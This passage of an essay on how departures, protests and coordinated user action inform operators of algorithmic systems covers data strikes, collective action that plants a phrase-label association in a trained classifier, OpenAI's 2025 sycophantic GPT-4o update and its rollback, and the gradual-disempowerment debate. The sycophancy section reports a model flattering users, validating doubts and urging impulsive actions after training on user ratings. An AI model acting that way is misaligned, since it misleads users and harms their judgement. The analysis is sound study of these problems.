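One person's departure barely affects a large model, but people can leave together. *Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term "data strike" for people withholding or deleting data to weaken the systems an organisation trains on that data. Strikers can stop using the service, use it with privacy tools, or demand deletion under laws such as the GDPR. They can also target a single function, such as film recommendations in one genre, or recruit heavy users, whose data matter more.

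Even so, a strike has to be large to affect a model noticeably. As a rough guide, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If a random 1% of users withdraw their data, that part of the error rises by about 0.5%, which nobody would notice. If half of users withdraw theirs, it rises by about 41%. Deleting data also doesn't change the model until the organisation retrains it.

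People who stay and coordinate can have far more influence. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied groups whose members change their own data according to an agreed plan. Suppose a freelance platform trains a classifier on 100,000 profiles, and an unusual phrase appears in 100 of them. If 200 other freelancers add the phrase to their profiles and choose the same skill label, at least two-thirds of profiles with the phrase will carry that label. A classifier that picks the most likely label will learn to connect the phrase with the label, although the group is only 0.2% of users. If the phrase already appeared in 5,000 profiles, the group might need more than 5,000 members to get the same result.

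The size a group needs therefore depends heavily on how rare its signal is. Hardt and colleagues tested their theory by training language models on freelancers' résumés and concluded that collectives of "exceedingly small fractional size" can exert significant control over a platform's model. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on this research, *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, success grows rapidly with the share of workers taking part.

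This control is narrow. The 200 freelancers can make the classifier attach a label to their phrase, but that doesn't lower its error rate for other people. They also need control over the data. Freelancers write their own profiles, whereas a borrower cannot record her own loan as repaid, so a collective of borrowers would have much less influence over a credit score. In Hirschman's terms, the freelancers are using something closer to voice than exit, because they have to stay on the platform for the plan to work.

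Newer studies give a more cautious picture of what groups can achieve.

- Groups can get in each other's way. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases in which a group that succeeded almost 100% of the time on its own succeeded only about 25% of the time when a second group was also acting.
- Members make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* (2025) analysed groups whose members follow the plan imperfectly, and a small, disciplined group can do better than a larger one that coordinates badly.
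- Privacy protection can weaken the group. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) looked at firms that train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The same limit makes it harder for a collective to steer the model.
- Large platforms may be easier targets. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests this, plausibly because a given share of a larger platform is more people, who can pool more data to work out which changes will succeed.

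Groups seldom know what others are planning. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on success that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. A drivers' association could use these limits to decide whether a campaign is worth its members' time.

An operator cannot assume that a coordinated group represents people the system serves badly, because fraudsters and advertisers can use the same methods. Robust training may even help them, since Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can create data that look like a badly served minority. When a group makes a coordinated change, the operator should find out what the group wants and check its complaint against other evidence.

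### Staying with a system that serves people badly

If departures are weak evidence of harm, retention is also weak evidence of good service. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

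During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It then ran A/B tests, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the responses of the version OpenAI chose and were more likely to come back to it daily. Staff responsible for the model's tone said the new version felt off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were good, and later said this was "the wrong call".

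Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update when its usage figures had not. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, and ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately objected to the flattery. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Waiting for people to leave might have taken a long time, since the test had suggested that they would return more often. The restored version also had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic.

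*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern under controlled conditions. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so it can't show whether people would have kept coming back for months. But it does show that a harmful quality can make people want to return, which is the opposite of what a correction signal requires.

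The people who use a chatbot most may not be the ones who benefit most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations do not show cause. Loneliness may lead to heavier chatbot use rather than result from it. Either way, a company that treated heavy use as success would count many people who were doing badly as successes.

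Companies still have a reasonable case for watching retention. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejected time spent as a measure of success and said that less time in the product often means it worked. But the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes this shows that ChatGPT is useful. For many tasks that is probably right, since few people go back to a translation tool that makes constant mistakes. The inference is weaker when the product affects people's judgement of whether it is helping them.

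Commercial pressure makes it harder to treat retention as just one piece of evidence. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A team that has to raise a number will find ways to do it that have little to do with serving people well. A developer can limit this by not training directly on retention and by letting people outside the growth team block a release.

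User complaints can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o, partly because they found its replacement cold. They had saved the model once before. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, but that could be about 100,000 people. Some may have had good reasons to prefer it, and others may have become dependent on its approval. Counting complaints or returning users would not distinguish these groups, so OpenAI would have to find out how these people were doing.

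### When institutions need people less

All of these difficulties arise even though operators still need users, workers and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove much of that need. It distinguishes two kinds of influence that keep economies and states working roughly in people's interests. People exert explicit influence through votes, boycotts, strikes and purchases. They also have implicit influence, because institutions depend on human labour and thinking and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

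Couriers who quit a delivery platform put less financial pressure on it once robots make most of the deliveries, even though their right to leave hasn't changed. Suppose couriers make 10,000 deliveries a day and the platform earns €5 on each. If a tenth of the couriers quit over unfair deactivations, the platform loses €5,000 a day and has a reason to fix its software. If robots later make 90% of the deliveries and a tenth of the remaining couriers quit, it loses only €500 a day, or nothing if the robots have spare capacity.

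Consumers could lose influence in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, while about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so their boycotts matter less. Leaving may also become harder as more of culture and social life runs through AI systems. People who refuse to use them could find it hard to take part in much of what others do, just as it is hard to deal with a court without a lawyer.

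Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by taxes on AI profits to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. AI-funded governments might likewise have less reason to listen to voters. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens, accepts this reasoning and argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated, at least for the two Gulf states. Those two fit the theory better as countries whose governments have provided generous benefits while allowing citizens little political power.

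*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to the paper, objects that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their human owners. Those owners would also decide what to buy, so companies and producers of culture would still have to please them. The notes conclude that the serious risks are misaligned AI and the concentration of power in a few people's hands, and that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is perhaps ten times less likely than either. They add that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

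This reply is more convincing for humanity as a whole than for the people who need exit rights. It accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital and that states could lose their incentive to put citizens' interests first. A courier or benefit claimant with no savings would lose leverage under either account. *Also very rough response*, a comment on the notes, questions even the protection that capital gives, asking how easily people could hold a share of the whole economy. It also argues that if an "aligned" system is one that does what its developer wants, the danger does not require misalignment.

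*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects instead that in gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and change course, sometimes abruptly. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats people as passive. But many past movements succeeded partly because workers could stop production or soldiers could refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues are asking what happens when people no longer have that leverage. Pensioners offer some hope, since governments court them although most no longer work, but those governments still depend on the taxes and cooperation of people who do.

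For now, most institutions still depend on people, but not necessarily on the particular people they decide about. An employer with thousands of applicants for one post can already ignore any who leave. A legal right to human review helps because it applies regardless of the applicant's value to the employer, but only if a regulator or court is willing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states therefore matters more for exit rights in the long run than their argument about companies.

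### A measurement plan

An operator or regulator can still learn from departures by collecting a few other facts. The first step is to follow everyone who arrives in a given month, including people who soon leave or abandon an application, and measure errors across the whole group. In the two-group example, this would give the 25% error rate among arrivals instead of the 16% among current users.

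The operator should calculate the share of each group that leaves, and split the groups by how easily their members could go elsewhere. Suppose a ride-hailing platform uses the same software in two cities and has a rival only in the second. Before an update, 2% of drivers leave each month in the first city and 6% in the second. Afterwards, 2.1% and 9% leave. With 1,000 drivers in each city, chance alone would seldom produce the second rise. The update probably introduced a fault that affects drivers in both cities, but those in the first have to put up with it, so the platform should look for the fault in both. It should also check whether the rival raised its pay that month, which could also explain the rise.

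A single optional question about why people left can separate those who left over a wrong decision from those who moved away or no longer need the service. But the people who answer may be unusually angry or loyal. Telephoning a random sample of leavers is better, and 400 completed interviews give a margin of error of about five percentage points. The interviewer should ask about specific events, because some leavers won't know that software made the decision. The interviewer also shouldn't work for the team whose bonus depends on retention.

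The most useful evidence often appears after a person leaves. A lender could ask rejected applicants for permission to check, a year later, whether they borrowed elsewhere and repaid. The lender was probably wrong to reject those who did. This check misses people whom every lender refused.

To learn whether rejected applicants would repay, the lender could approve a few of them at random. Of 100 such loans, about 20 would go to creditworthy people. If the lender earns €400 on a good loan and loses €2,000 on a bad one, as assumed earlier, the test would cost €152,000. Loans a tenth of the size would reduce the cost to about €15,000 and still show whether people repay small sums. A welfare agency could contact a random sample of people who stopped claiming, check whether they were still eligible, and restore payments to those who were.

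Departures are more informative when the operator compares them with the rate of successful appeals and an audit of randomly chosen decisions. The audit has to include decisions about people who neither left nor complained.

| Departures | Appeals | Errors in the audit | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Many | People cannot leave, or do not know about the errors | Notify them and reopen similar cases |
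| Few | Many | Many | People depend on the service and are trying to change it | Repair the system and suspend harmful decisions |
| Many | Few | Many | People have given up on complaining | Contact leavers and fix the appeals process |
| Many | Few | Few | People have better alternatives or have finished with the service | Ask leavers before changing the model |

The first row describes the most dangerous case, because an operator that looks only at departures and appeals will believe the system is working well. A regulator should require the random audit first and use departures to decide where to look more closely. It should also ask for figures by group, since a good average can hide a small group with many errors. If a group is too small for reliable monthly figures, the operator can combine several months or audit more of that group's decisions.
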